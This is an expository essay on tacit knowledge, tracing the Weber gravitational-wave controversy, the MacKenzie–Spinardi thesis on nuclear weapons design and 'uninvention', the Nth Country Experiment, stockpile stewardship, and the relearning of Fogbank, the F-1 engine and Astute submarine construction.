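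A researcher with only the published paper has no such evidence. Collins therefore proposed that experimenters should report how hard a result was to get, which he called a second-order measure of skill. He had used the idea before, in a paper with Trevor Pinch and Larry Carbone. In an example he made up, the first success took 17 months and about 165 day-long runs with different set-ups. A new sample now takes around 7 two-hour runs, though anything from 1 to 13 is normal. A chart could show the number of runs for each of the last ten samples.

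Such a note would take up little space and would have warned the Glasgow group not to settle for a value that repeated for one morning, though it would not teach anybody to grease a thread. Collins conceded that authors have a reason to leave it out, because scientific papers conventionally describe the work as effortless and admitting difficulty would look like weakness.

### Weber's gravitational waves

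The Glasgow group could confirm that their trust was justified because they knew what success would look like. A crystal that rang for long enough would settle the argument. Experimenters who tried to check the first claims to have detected gravitational waves had no comparable sign of success.

The American physicist Joseph Weber built the first working detector, a large aluminium bar that a passing gravitational wave should set ringing. Noise also disturbs such a bar, so Weber looked for disturbances that occurred in two distant bars at the same time. *Robert Dicke and the naissance of experimental gravity physics, 1957-1967* (2016) summarizes his 1969 and 1970 reports of simultaneous disturbances in bars 1,000 kilometres apart, with an estimated change in length of about one part in 10¹⁶.

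The announcement caused a sensation but puzzled theorists, because Weber was detecting waves about 1,000 times as often as calculations from general relativity suggested he should. In Germany, Peter Kafka considered the possible sources and found them all unlikely, according to *Gravitational-wave research as an emerging field in the Max Planck Society* (2020). Weber also reported that the events followed a 24-hour cycle that matched the direction of the centre of the galaxy. James Levine, who later helped to run one of the rival experiments, recalled that this pattern, more than anything else, persuaded him and others to attempt a replication. The pattern later vanished. It should never have looked convincing, because the Earth does not block gravitational waves, so the cycle should have lasted 12 hours.

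Six other groups looked for the waves and found none. By 1975 nearly all physicists had concluded that Weber was wrong.

Collins, who interviewed the scientists during the dispute, argued that the negative results could not have settled it on their own. Running such an experiment takes skill, much of it tacit, and the only reliable sign that someone has done it properly is that they get the right result. A good detector would find strong gravitational waves if they were reaching the Earth and nothing if they were not. Physicists therefore could not tell which detectors were good without knowing whether the waves were there, which is what they had built the detectors to find out. This circular problem is called the experimenters' regress. Collins concluded that physicists rejected Weber's claims because certain scientists worked hard to get everyone to agree on which experiments were competent.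 *Two Kinds of Case Study and a New Agreement* (Franklin and Collins, 2016) identifies one of these scientists as Richard Garwin.

### Franklin's reply

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), the philosopher Allan Franklin argues that physicists had good independent reasons to reject Weber's results. Weber's critics exchanged data and analysis programs and confirmed one another's results. They also fed pulses of known energy into their detectors and could detect them, whereas Weber could not detect such pulses with his method of analysis. When Weber objected that his method was better for real waves, the critics applied it to their own data and still found no gravitational waves.

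Weber's analysis also contained plain mistakes. He admitted that an error in his computer program had produced false coincidences. He once reported coincidences between two sets of data that turned out to have been recorded four hours apart. Critics suspected him of adjusting his threshold, the level above which a disturbance counted as a signal, until he got the result he wanted. Garwin and Levine showed by computer simulation that this could produce a false signal, and Kafka showed the same with real data.

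Franklin (2010), in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*, describes several of Weber's replies to his critics. Weber suggested that his bars might store energy that a wave could release, which would make them more sensitive than anyone assumed. Ronald Drever's group tested this by injecting pulses too weak to detect into its own bar for two months, and none of them became detectable. Weber also argued that real waves came in longer pulses than his critics expected, but Drever looked for long pulses and found none. In 1976 Weber published an analysis meant to show that his signal persisted at many different thresholds. Nobody tried to refute it, and Franklin takes this to mean that Weber had lost all credibility on the subject by then.

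Collins replied that he had never claimed that the critics behaved irrationally or that replication was impossible. On calibration, he argued that an artificial pulse is only a substitute for a gravitational wave. Weber could have denied that an electrical push on a bar resembles such a wave, and Collins thought that doing so could have let him defend his case for longer. Collins also pointed out that other physicists had criticized all but one of the six failed replications. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, Franklin agrees that calibration was unusually open to dispute in this case, because in most experiments nobody seriously doubts that the test signal is a fair substitute.

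Franklin's argument about Weber's mistakes is stronger than Collins's. Two detectors cannot have responded to the same wave four hours apart, whatever gravitational waves are like, and a programming error is an error whether or not the waves exist. Physicists could recognize both mistakes without knowing the right answer in advance, so their reasoning was not circular. Collins is right that these mistakes did not prove that the critics' own detectors worked, and the lack of response to Weber's 1976 paper supports Collins's view that the community stopped arguing before it had answered every point.

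Franklin and Collins have since moved closer in their views. In their joint paper, they describe their remaining disagreement as an ordinary one between historians, over method and what the participants intended. Franklin relied largely on published papers and Collins on interviews. In *Relativistic Lighthouses*, Kennefick (2014), a historian of the field who learned from both, thought they had been saying very similar things all along.

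In September 2015, large interferometers detected a gravitational wave, and almost no one in the field disputed it. Collins was convinced within three days, though he maintains that a sociologist should explain the agreement without appealing to the wave being real. In his view, the detection also lets physicists judge later detectors by what they find, just as laser builders could always judge a laser by whether it worked.

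## Designing nuclear weapons: what drawings and computer codes leave out

Nuclear weapons design is a harder test of the idea of tacit knowledge than the laser or the sapphire measurement, because by the 1980s designers had put much of what they knew into computer programs. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that tacit knowledge was still crucial. They concluded that people could, in a qualified sense, "uninvent" nuclear weapons, because if design stopped for long enough, a later generation would have to work much of it out again, whatever the archives contained.

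The two Edinburgh researchers relied on the history of the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories, and the record of later national programmes. They had no security clearance and asked for no secrets. They asked about how designers work and what they need to know, not about the features of any weapon.

### From 38 scientists to 3,000

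The idea of an atomic bomb was largely in place by April 1943, when the physicist Robert Serber lectured on it to the first recruits at Los Alamos. Some physicists thought the rest would be easy. Eugene Wigner told his friend Edward Teller not to bother joining the laboratory, because he thought it would be obvious how to build a bomb once factories had made enough fissile material (the uranium or plutonium whose nuclei split in the explosion). J. Robert Oppenheimer, later the laboratory's director, wrote in May 1942 that "three experienced men and perhaps an equal number of younger ones" could solve the theoretical problems.

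The first staffing plan, drawn up that autumn, provided for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Some of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on the site, but much of it came from tasks that had looked simple. For example, the physicists had expected to get one major component more or less ready-made from the military, but they had to design it themselves.

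In the first half of 1944, scientists at Los Alamos discovered that plutonium from reactors behaved differently from the tiny samples they had studied. They had to abandon one of their designs, and colleagues had to talk Oppenheimer out of resigning. The replacement depended on the flow of materials under explosive pressure, a subject most of them knew less well, and their early work on it was too formal and mathematical. According to a history that MacKenzie and Spinardi quote, most of the simple, intuitive ideas that gave the group a physical understanding of the problem came from discussions with Geoffrey Taylor, a very experienced British specialist.

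This history is good evidence that a sound theory of a device can leave out most of the work of making one, but weaker evidence that the missing knowledge was tacit. The surprise about plutonium was a fact that anyone could write down once someone had measured it. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that Los Alamos may have needed only explicit knowledge from other disciplines, such as metallurgy and engineering, although they read the record differently. Taylor's contribution best supports their argument, because the physicists already had the mathematics but lacked his feel for the subject.

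### What a million lines of code left out

By the late 1980s, designers at Los Alamos and at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, did much of their work with simulation programs, which they called codes. A modern American code was 100,000 to 1,000,000 lines long, and the designers had many of them. They also had the fastest computers in the world.

The codes used well-established physics, but the designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that they could not predict an explosion from first principles. One said that nobody could write down all the relevant equations, let alone solve them, and that even the latest codes left out "major pieces of physics". Another estimated that the codes accounted for 95 percent of the physical phenomena at best, and sometimes only 50 percent. Designers therefore adjusted each code to match measurements from past nuclear tests and would not use a new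 code until it reproduced earlier results. Even then, they thought a prediction was pretty good if the actual energy released was within 25 percent of it.

Sometimes a code gave the right answer and nobody knew why. Most test measurements recorded the combined effect of everything that happened over a short period, and instruments placed inside a weapon would have stopped it from working. Several models could therefore fit the same result. A model that fitted might be badly wrong under some untested conditions, and the designers did not know which ones.

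Designers bridged the gap with what they called judgement. An experienced designer had a feel for which parts of a code to trust and which approximations to make when writing one. She could also estimate how a weapon's age, the temperature or a quirk of production would affect it. One designer tried to write all this down in a classified textbook but failed. "It's too dynamic," he said. A newcomer with a background in the right kind of physics took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One interviewee counted about fifty good designers in the United States in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976. Another put the late-1980s figure at about seventy.

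The failed textbook suggests that some design knowledge is tacit, because secrecy cannot explain the failure. The author was writing for colleagues who were allowed to know everything he knew. But he was only one author, and "too dynamic" may mean that the knowledge kept going out of date. In that case, a textbook would be a poor place to keep the knowledge, but it might still be possible to write it down.

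Designers also exercised judgement as a group. Younger designers learned by working beside senior ones, who reviewed their simulations and their interpretations of test data. The review was fierce. One designer told Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who studied Livermore, that perhaps one proposal in twenty reached the test schedule, and that he had seen men in tears over the reaction to their proposals.

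Drawings had gaps too. Parts picked up nicks and scratches in the factory, and discarding or fully testing every one would have cost too much. The production plants sent reports to the laboratories, where designers decided which defects mattered. In the late 1980s Livermore handled 150 to 200 of these reports a month for each weapon system. One insider conceded that "documentation has never been sufficiently exact to ensure replication" and that people in the plants learned how to make things work anyway. Later batches of a weapon could differ from the first because suppliers had closed, materials had changed or the original workers had left. The United States later had this problem with Fogbank, a material it had to relearn how to make.

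The laboratories stood to benefit from this testimony. If weapons depended on judgement, and judgement depended on testing, then a ban on nuclear tests was dangerous and the designers were irreplaceable. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that neither the minority of staff who favoured a ban nor the computer specialists, who had the most reason to defend the codes, denied the role of tacit knowledge. A more serious limit is that most of the interviewees had spent their careers on compact, highly refined weapons whose performance was very sensitive to small changes. Larger, simpler weapons are less sensitive, and the interviews provide much less evidence about how much judgement is needed to design them.

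### What nuclear tests added

Full-scale tests supplied numbers that designers could not derive from theory. Between 10 and 30 percent of American tests were done to investigate physical models rather than to try out a particular weapon. Tests also showed people when they were wrong. MacKenzie and Spinardi found an example in the three-year voluntary moratorium on testing that began in 1958.

Older staff recalled that they came to depend on the codes and believe them more during those years, especially once some senior colleagues had left. Young designers were the most inclined to believe their calculations. After the moratorium, the laboratories conducted an underground nuclear test to investigate how ageing affected weapons. The test showed that they had severely underestimated the effects, and it cast doubt on many weapons in the stockpile.

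Without tests, confidence in the software had grown while a serious error went uncorrected. Many of the senior designers had stayed on, but their judgement did not reveal the full extent of the error either. The episode supports the designers' claim that code was not enough, but it also counts against treating judgement as a substitute for data. According to a report by the National Academies, experimental data in the present American programme show where a code does and does not match reality, and also sharpen the insight of the people who rely on the code.

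### Starting from an American design

If written knowledge were enough, a country with the fissile material and a detailed description of a working bomb could copy it without much trouble. MacKenzie and Spinardi compared this expectation with what is known of the national programmes. The table gives their approximate dates for the first five programmes.

| Country | Start of programme | First test | Significant contact with earlier designers | Began by copying |
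|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | No | None known |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | No | None known |

The Soviet team had documents about the American bomb but no members who had worked on it. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British mission to Los Alamos, had given Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of an American plutonium bomb. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, decided that copying it was safer than relying on his own team's design. He asked for 70 people, and officials questioned why he needed so many, but he turned out to need many times that number.

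Khariton later said that the documents had not substantially reduced the experimental work, because his staff had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. Engineering caused more trouble than nuclear physics, and the project had to bring in senior engineers to run it. According to those involved, the weapon they tested was very close to the American one but not quite identical.

Britain also had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos as members of its mission. Afterwards they helped write a manual from memory, hoping it would spare them the laborious work the Americans had done. They could list the components and explain the principle, but they knew much less about how to make the parts, since nobody in the mission had worked on every aspect of the project. The first plan for a British atomic research establishment, in 1944, allowed for fewer than 400 staff to work on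 both reactors and weapons. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them on weapons, and they were still solving serious problems in the last months before the test.

MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that both efforts were closer to reinvention than to copying. Their statement that the British failed to duplicate the American bomb is a little unfair. The British first altered the design because they thought it unsafe for an aircraft to take off with a fully assembled weapon, and meeting that different requirement would have taken new work however good their instructions were.

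The dates are also poor evidence of how hard the design was. Every country in the table had to build an industry to produce fissile material while designing a bomb, so nobody knows how long the design alone would have taken. Governments also differed in how urgently they wanted the weapon and how much they would spend on it. Britain, which had both documents and experienced people, took about as long as France, which apparently had neither. If contact with earlier designers were decisive, Britain should have been quicker, unless shortages of money and staff offset its advantage.

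The Livermore case avoids one of these complications because the laboratory could draw on the existing American stock of fissile material. Staff with the right clearances could read everything that Los Alamos had recorded, but relations between the two laboratories were bad and few of Livermore's staff had designed a weapon. Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, failed, and one left the tower that held the device standing. The laboratory took two years to achieve a success. The failures are weaker evidence for the importance of tacit knowledge because they reflect ambition as well as inexperience. Livermore had deliberately tried something different from what Los Alamos had done. MacKenzie and Spinardi also point out that the overseas programmes all seem to have succeeded with their first tests, which at first sight counts against their own thesis.

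### Iraq's purchases

By the 1980s a country starting a nuclear weapons programme could buy things that Los Alamos had needed to invent, including computers, textbooks and specialized equipment. Iraq's programme began in the 1970s with ample money and high priority. Its staff searched the open literature thoroughly, obtained weapons-related computer programs, and acquired much of what they needed from Western companies. When international inspectors dismantled the programme after the 1991 Gulf War, they found several designs, each an improvement on the last, but none was finished. Western experts thought that the version under consideration could go off by accident, and one inspector feared that a fall from a desk might set it off.

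MacKenzie and Spinardi blame Iraq's difficulties on a shortage of skilled people, in line with an assessment that called this the country's "nuclear Achilles heel". But Iraq also faced material obstacles. In 1981 Israel bombed the reactor that may have been Iraq's intended source of plutonium, which left it with the harder task of enriching uranium. Other governments also intercepted some of the equipment. The case therefore shows that a rich buyer could not simply purchase the capability, but it does not show how much of the remaining difficulty was due to a lack of tacit knowledge.

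A list of purchases also leaves out what scientists learn as students. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, found that successful nuclear states relied on their own scientists and almost never recruited foreigners for significant work. They sent many of the first generation abroad for training, often in civilian nuclear laboratories. Five South African laboratory heads, for instance, had trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. They could learn useful skills in handling nuclear materials there without meeting a bomb designer.

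### The case for uninvention

A skill that nobody practises or teaches is lost when the last person who has it dies, whereas copies of a widely distributed text will probably survive anything short of a catastrophe. MacKenzie and Spinardi saw no reason why recreating a lost skill should be easier than creating it was. They imagined a gap of perhaps two generations in the design and production of nuclear weapons. After that, a government with detailed records might still need considerable time and effort to rebuild an arsenal, and other countries might detect the attempt before it succeeded. They did not claim that the knowledge would vanish completely.

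First, hardness information would survive, in that everybody would still know that the weapons work. *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns* (Burr, 2003) quotes General Leslie Groves, who directed the wartime project, telling congressional investigators in 1945 that the "big secret" was that "the thing went off". The Soviet government moved from modest research to an all-out programme only after the American bombs exploded. Later programmes also knew which broad approaches had succeeded, so they did not have to pursue all the approaches at once, as the Americans had. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs made the step faster than it had.

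Relevant skills would also survive in other trades if the bomb were uninvented. Nuclear power engineers handle similar materials and combine theory, experiment and computer models in similar ways. Some civilian and military industries work with precise explosions.

Finally, there might be a simpler route to a bomb than the well-documented programmes took, since they all wanted a first bomb that would lead to a sophisticated arsenal. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that a group with stolen fissile material could make a crude weapon with ordinary equipment. Teller dismissed such ideas as a myth, and Taylor later put his name to a more cautious analysis, according to which the work was unlikely to go smoothly without people experienced in the particular techniques. Nobody is known to have tried, so MacKenzie and Spinardi left the question open.

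With these concessions, the thesis is mainly that a lack of tacit knowledge delays weapons programmes. The historian Michael Aaron Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), says that this lack makes a programme fail more often early on, cost more and take longer, but is unlikely to stop it. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, likewise treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a system that also includes materials, institutions and the meanings people attach to the weapons.

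### Three physicists and a design on paper

Livermore had already tested how far a newcomer could get with documents. In the Nth Country Experiment, which ran from 1964 to 1967, it asked physicists with recent PhDs and no knowledge of nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources. The "Nth country" was whichever state might get the bomb next. Two physicists began the work, and a third replaced one of them partway through. They worked part-time and spent about three person-years on the project.

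The rules guarded against the kind of learning that Collins had found among laser builders. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which published the declassified records, the physicists could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, in case a surprised expression gave something away. They chose the harder of two known approaches, partly because it was a more appealing problem. Their final design apparently contained enough engineering detail for a machine shop to work from. In April 1967 the design underwent a "hypothetical test". After the physicists had briefed officials around the country, a Livermore weapons designer told them that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

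Three people who had no contact with weapons designers produced a design that experts considered credible. This is the strongest evidence against MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument, at least for the design of a basic weapon. Oppenheimer's estimate of half a dozen theorists is about right for a design on paper, though it looks absurdly low beside a staff of 3,000.

The physicists never built their design, though. They made no fissile material, cast no components and never found out what would have gone wrong in the workshop, where the Soviet and British programmes had most of their trouble. In their report, they assumed that the imaginary country would have explosives plants, fabrication shops and several hundred staff to produce the plutonium. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) concludes that the limiting factor was access to fissile material, not scientific know-how.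 The experiment supports this for the science of the design, but it could not test manufacturing know-how, because the physicists assumed that somebody else would supply it.

The physicists also had help beyond the library. According to Nautilus, they used Livermore's computers, and when they wanted to run an experiment, they described it in writing and anonymous bomb designers calculated the result and sent it back. Those designers had years of experience and codes adjusted to match real explosions. An isolated country would have to do the experiments itself and decide whether to trust the results. The physicists were not typical either, since James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, said they ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. Frank thought that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts about a weapon, but that transferring "knowledge and understanding"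 was much more difficult.

### Knowledge shared among specialists

The Nth Country physicists could keep a whole design in their heads, but producing and maintaining an arsenal takes more knowledge than any one person at a weapons laboratory could have. Benjamin Sims uses this point to argue against the idea that nuclear weapons could be uninvented. In his view, weapons knowledge is spread across many specialities and changes rather than vanishes. He uses the term *transactional knowledge* for the know-how that different specialist groups use to make technical decisions together.

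The scratched components described by MacKenzie and Spinardi illustrate this well. A factory worker can see the scratch, and a designer can estimate what it might do to the explosion. To decide whether to use the part, they need to know what to report, whom to ask and how far to trust the answer. Drawings and simulation codes don't contain this knowledge, and no single expert has all of it. This would also explain why twenty people returning from Los Alamos could not bring all of the laboratory's expertise with them.

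On this view, the retirement of the last person who designed a tested weapon matters less than MacKenzie and Spinardi feared, because other groups continue the work and redivide it among themselves. Sims is probably right that knowledge is more likely to change gradually than to be lost suddenly while a laboratory stays open and well funded. His objection is weaker against the case MacKenzie and Spinardi had in mind, a gap of two generations, because the groups themselves would have dispersed. Even gradual change may leave a laboratory without the knowledge that a particular old weapon requires.

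### Designers who have never tested a weapon

The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992. Martz (2014), in a paper from Los Alamos, says that designers lost their most important tool, as well as the steady work of designing and producing new weapons that had developed and maintained their skills. The government responded with the Stockpile Stewardship Program, which *Does nuclear stockpile stewardship's science diminish global security?* (Prager and Córdova Carrizales, 2026) dates to 1994. The program paid for giant lasers, X-ray machines, supercomputers and underground experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion.

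Gusterson followed the change at Livermore, where he had begun his fieldwork in 1987. In the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?*, he argues that nuclear tests had tested people as much as weapons. Scientists served their apprenticeships through the tests, which also determined their standing in the laboratory. Stewardship experiments took over both functions. Gusterson (2005) describes what the new generation had to learn, such as how to extract information from test records that had sat in filing cabinets since the 1950s and 1960s, and how to convert old two-dimensional codes into three-dimensional ones for new computers. Training became longer and more formal, and the laboratories codified more of what their veterans knew.

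Laboratory managers told Gusterson that the reliability of the stockpile still depended on expert judgement, and that the new programme could build and test that judgement as nuclear explosions once had. In the 1980s the laboratories had insisted that they could not guarantee ageing weapons without nuclear tests, but in 1993 one of the directors offered to do without tests if the laboratories kept the same resources. Either the laboratories exaggerated the need for tests in the 1980s or they have since exaggerated how well the new programme replaces them, and the published evidence does not settle which.

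There are reasons to worry about the second possibility. A retired designer told Gusterson in 1995 that an inexperienced designer with a code is like a drunk driver, wrongly convinced of his own good judgement. According to a 2012 Department of Energy report, the programme's largest laser was not producing the energies that the simulation codes had predicted. Designers now base their confidence on agreement between codes and smaller experiments, and on agreement among themselves. Nuclear tests used to give them results that did not depend on anyone's opinion. Without those tests, their position is closer to that of the physicists who argued over Weber's detectors.

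New designers at least have a new weapon to work on. Gibson, who writes for Los Alamos, describes an engineer who came to the laboratory with no experience of weapons design and joined the team developing the W93, the first new American nuclear weapon in nearly thirty years. He had to learn the specifics at the laboratory because universities cannot teach them.

Ray Kidder, a veteran Livermore designer who had publicly disputed the need for nuclear tests in the 1980s, also disagreed with the stewardship programme that replaced them. Under stewardship, scientists change weapons as they refurbish them, and with each change they must judge again whether the weapon will still work. Kidder wanted to replace ageing weapons with identical copies of tested designs. Designers would then have less to do, but factories would have to make the same parts from the same materials decades after the people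 who first made them had gone.

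## Relearning abandoned technologies: Fogbank, the F-1 engine and Astute submarines

Kidder's plan to replace old warheads with identical copies assumed that factories could resume making materials they had abandoned. The United States tested this assumption with Fogbank, a secret material in the W76, the warhead on the Navy's Trident missiles. The government had made Fogbank for years and then stopped. It decided in 2000 to make more but did not succeed until 2008.

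Several usual explanations for a failed copy do not apply to Fogbank. The United States had invented the material itself, so no rival was withholding know-how. Everyone involved knew the task was possible, because nuclear tests had shown that warheads containing Fogbank worked and the engineers wanted the same material, not an improved one.

### What remained of the old process

The Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made Fogbank in the 1970s and 1980s. In the early 1990s, the government decided to end production and dismantle the Fogbank facility. No one was planning to refurbish the W76 yet, so the people who closed the facility had no particular reason to prepare for reopening it.

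The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the American weapons plants, began a programme in 2000 to keep the W76 in service for decades longer. The NNSA identified Fogbank as one of the programme's highest risks, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The NNSA had kept few records of how Fogbank was made, and almost all the staff who understood its production had retired or left. The only Fogbank plant still standing was a pilot plant that had made small quantities for tests.

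NNSA planned to build a new facility early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and look into a substitute material in case Fogbank proved too difficult. The plan was sensible, but NNSA did not carry out any of its three parts properly.

The new facility opened about a year late. Y-12 had not built a manufacturing facility for 30 years, so NNSA had lost practice at building factories as well as at making Fogbank. The contractor underestimated how long it would take to train and certify staff and calibrate the instruments. NNSA and the contractor also disagreed about which safety rules applied. NNSA insisted on stricter ones at a late stage, so the contractor had to install equipment that could withstand earthquakes and severe weather.

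The pilot plant ran from 2000 to 2003, when NNSA moved the money to other warheads. Engineers did more work there from 2004, though less than they had planned, and found that certain techniques greatly affected the quality of the product. NNSA dropped the idea of a substitute early because it was confident that it could make Fogbank again, having done so before. It also could not yet show with computer models that another material would behave in the same way, and the Navy preferred one with a record in nuclear tests. Yet NNSA had already concluded, in its own review of an earlier warhead refurbishment, that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

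In March 2007 NNSA discovered problems with the final batches of Fogbank. It launched an emergency effort called "Code Blue", which gave Fogbank priority at the laboratories and plants, but NNSA still missed its deadline. The first refurbished warhead slipped from September 2007 to September 2008.

GAO put the extra cost at $69 million, of which only $22 million went on solving the production problems. NNSA spent $23 million on developing the substitute after all, and $24 million on keeping the Pantex assembly plant in Texas on standby, which included maintaining the skills of technicians who had no refurbished warheads to assemble. Some popular accounts count the $23 million twice and give a total of $92 million.

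### The impurity

A 2009 article in Los Alamos's *Nuclear Weapons Journal*, "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained", explained what had gone wrong. According to the summary in TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, engineers reconstructed the process from historical records because most of the people who had worked on it were no longer available. The problem was that the new material was purer than the original Fogbank.

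The old cleaning method had left an impurity in the ingredients that slightly changed the structure of the material, and a later stage of production depended on that change. Modern cleaning removed more of the impurity, so the later stage gave poor results. The original makers had not known this, and had never controlled the amount of the impurity or documented its importance. They had noted production failures similar to those the new team encountered.

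Once investigators had found the cause, the new team worked out how much of the impurity Fogbank needed, added it in a separate step and monitored the amount, which the original makers had not controlled. NNSA recertified the process in 2008.

Fogbank is an industrial example of unrecognized knowledge, much like Collins's baker, whose dough rises because the shelf happens to be warm. Better record-keeping alone might not have prevented the problem. A complete manual written in 1985 would have described the old cleaning method, but a reader in 2005 would have seen no harm in cleaning the ingredients better.

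The retired staff could not have explained the impurity either. They might have helped, for instance by insisting on the old cleaning method out of habit or by recognizing a kind of failure they had seen before. But the agency can hardly be said to have lost this knowledge when they left, since none of them had it. The old plant had produced good Fogbank because its ingredients, equipment and routines happened to work together, and the government broke up that combination when it closed the plant.

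Fogbank also shows how a group can recover from such a loss without the original experts. The new team had some records, a pilot plant, modern chemistry and the money to keep trying. They could presumably also compare their material with original Fogbank from the old warheads. MacKenzie and Spinardi predicted that reviving weapons design after a long gap would be partly reinvention, and the prediction holds up fairly well for this one material. But the gap was much shorter than the two generations they had in mind, and the rest of the weapons complex had stayed open.

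### Whether the agency forgot

NNSA denied that it had lost the recipe for Fogbank. In answers that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reprinted as *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency said that it had needed to recreate a whole production capability, that any complex new process brings such difficulties, and that the loss of experienced people had complicated the work. It also called the new Fogbank "as good as, if not better than, the original product".

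GAO had written more bluntly that NNSA "had lost knowledge of how to manufacture the material". Philip Coyle, a former deputy director of Livermore, agreed in the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters*: "I don't know how this happened that we forgot how to make fogbank." An agency spokesman told the newspaper that the department had not lost its crucial skills, though he called retaining experienced scientists and training new ones "an ongoing concern".

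The two accounts can be reconciled. The agency may well have kept a recipe, meaning a list of ingredients and steps, since its engineers had enough records to reconstruct the process. But it could not produce good Fogbank by following those records. GAO's description is therefore more accurate about what the agency could do, though the agency's answer is defensible as a statement about its files.

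Both sides of the debate had reasons to favour a particular version of the story. NNSA needed Congress and the Navy to trust its work. People who wanted new warheads could cite Fogbank as proof that nobody could maintain the old ones indefinitely, and arms control advocates feared that others would use any loss of expertise to justify a return to nuclear testing. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*, written by critics of the weapons programme, instead concluded from the Los Alamos article that the government only had to put some emphasis on production. This makes the recovery sound too easy, because Code Blue emphasised production heavily and failed at first. But the critics are right that the agency solved the problem without designing a new warhead or exploding an old one.

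Lost knowledge explains only part of the delay, because poor management also left the engineers too little time to relearn what had been lost. GAO noted that the new facility opened a year late and that the warhead programme then ran late by almost exactly as long. If the facility had opened on time, the engineers would have had twice as long to find the impurity before the deadline.

Fogbank was not the only thing holding up deliveries. In February 2009 NNSA announced that the Navy had accepted the first refurbished W76 into the stockpile. In May a Navy spokesman said the Navy had received none, and an engineer at Pantex said the warhead was still in pieces. By then the agency said it had solved the Fogbank problems and was examining possible minor defects in the system that arms and fires the weapon.

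### A plastic the agency could not replace

NNSA had a similar problem with a plastic in the B61 bomb, which it refurbished in the same years. It planned to reuse the plastic instead of making it again, and drew up a production schedule before fully checking that it could. Tests then showed that the old plastic did not work properly under certain conditions. The agency spent an extra $11 million trying to develop a better one, but this time it could not make a version that kept its shape and worked under all conditions.

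GAO found that much of this effort had been unnecessary. NNSA was testing the bomb against military requirements from the 1960s, including conditions the armed forces no longer used. The responsible military command should have reviewed the critical requirement in 2001 or 2002. It took two more years to tell NNSA that the requirement was obsolete and another two to change it.

After that, NNSA could use the original plastic but no longer manufactured it. A separate decision to take other B61s out of service solved the problem, because engineers could remove the plastic from those bombs and put it in the ones they were refurbishing. Reusing the plastic is a practical way around the lost process, but only while the supply of old bombs lasts.

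Unlike the old Fogbank documents, which omitted something essential, the B61 documents preserved a requirement that no longer mattered. The agency lacked an up-to-date understanding of why the requirement was there and whether it still applied. A later engineer who finds an unexplained number in a specification can't tell whether it is essential or a leftover, so the safe course is to follow it, which may be expensive.

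### Taking apart a Moon rocket's engine

Five F-1 engines powered the first stage of the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon and last flew in 1973. About 40 years later, a group of mostly young engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama took apart a stored F-1 and scanned its parts to make computer models. In January 2013 they test-fired its gas generator, a small burner that drives the pumps feeding the main engine. They wanted to learn from the old design because NASA was considering a modernized F-1 for a new rocket.

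The drawings for the Saturn V survive, despite a popular story that NASA lost them. However, they do not fully describe the engines that flew. Workers in the 1960s did much of the welding and fitting by hand and solved problems as they came up, so finished engines differed from the drawings and from one another. The drawings also rely on welding skills and manufacturing methods that factories have since largely replaced.

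The F-1 engineers had an advantage over the Fogbank team because they could measure a complete original part by part. A scan can show where a builder departed from the drawing, but not why, or which departures the engine needs to run. Firing an original gas generator does not answer these questions either, because it tests what the original workers built, not whether the new engineers could build another. The project shows that people can learn a great deal from surviving hardware, but because NASA has not built a new F-1, it is still unknown whether drawings and a specimen would be enough to make a working copy.

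### A gap between submarines

Britain never stopped operating nuclear submarines, but in the 1990s it let its ability to design and build them decline. Designers had finished most of their work on the previous class, the Vanguard missile submarines, years before the government ordered the first three Astute attack submarines in 1997. The shipyard at Barrow-in-Furness had cut most of its workforce as orders dwindled. The Ministry of Defence had also cut its technical staff and given the contractor much of the responsibility for the design.

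The programme soon fell behind. From 2003 the American submarine builder Electric Boat sent experienced people to help, particularly with the computer-aided design software that the British designers were struggling to use. The first submarine, HMS *Astute*, entered service in 2010, several years late and far over budget.

The American help resembles the visit that let the Glasgow physicists measure a high Q, because in both cases a struggling group improved after working with people who had recent experience. But the British government also renegotiated the contract and put in more money in 2003, so the help does not account for all of the improvement. The submarine was also a new design, and the shipyard was using new software to produce it, so some of the trouble would probably have arisen even if every Vanguard designer had stayed.

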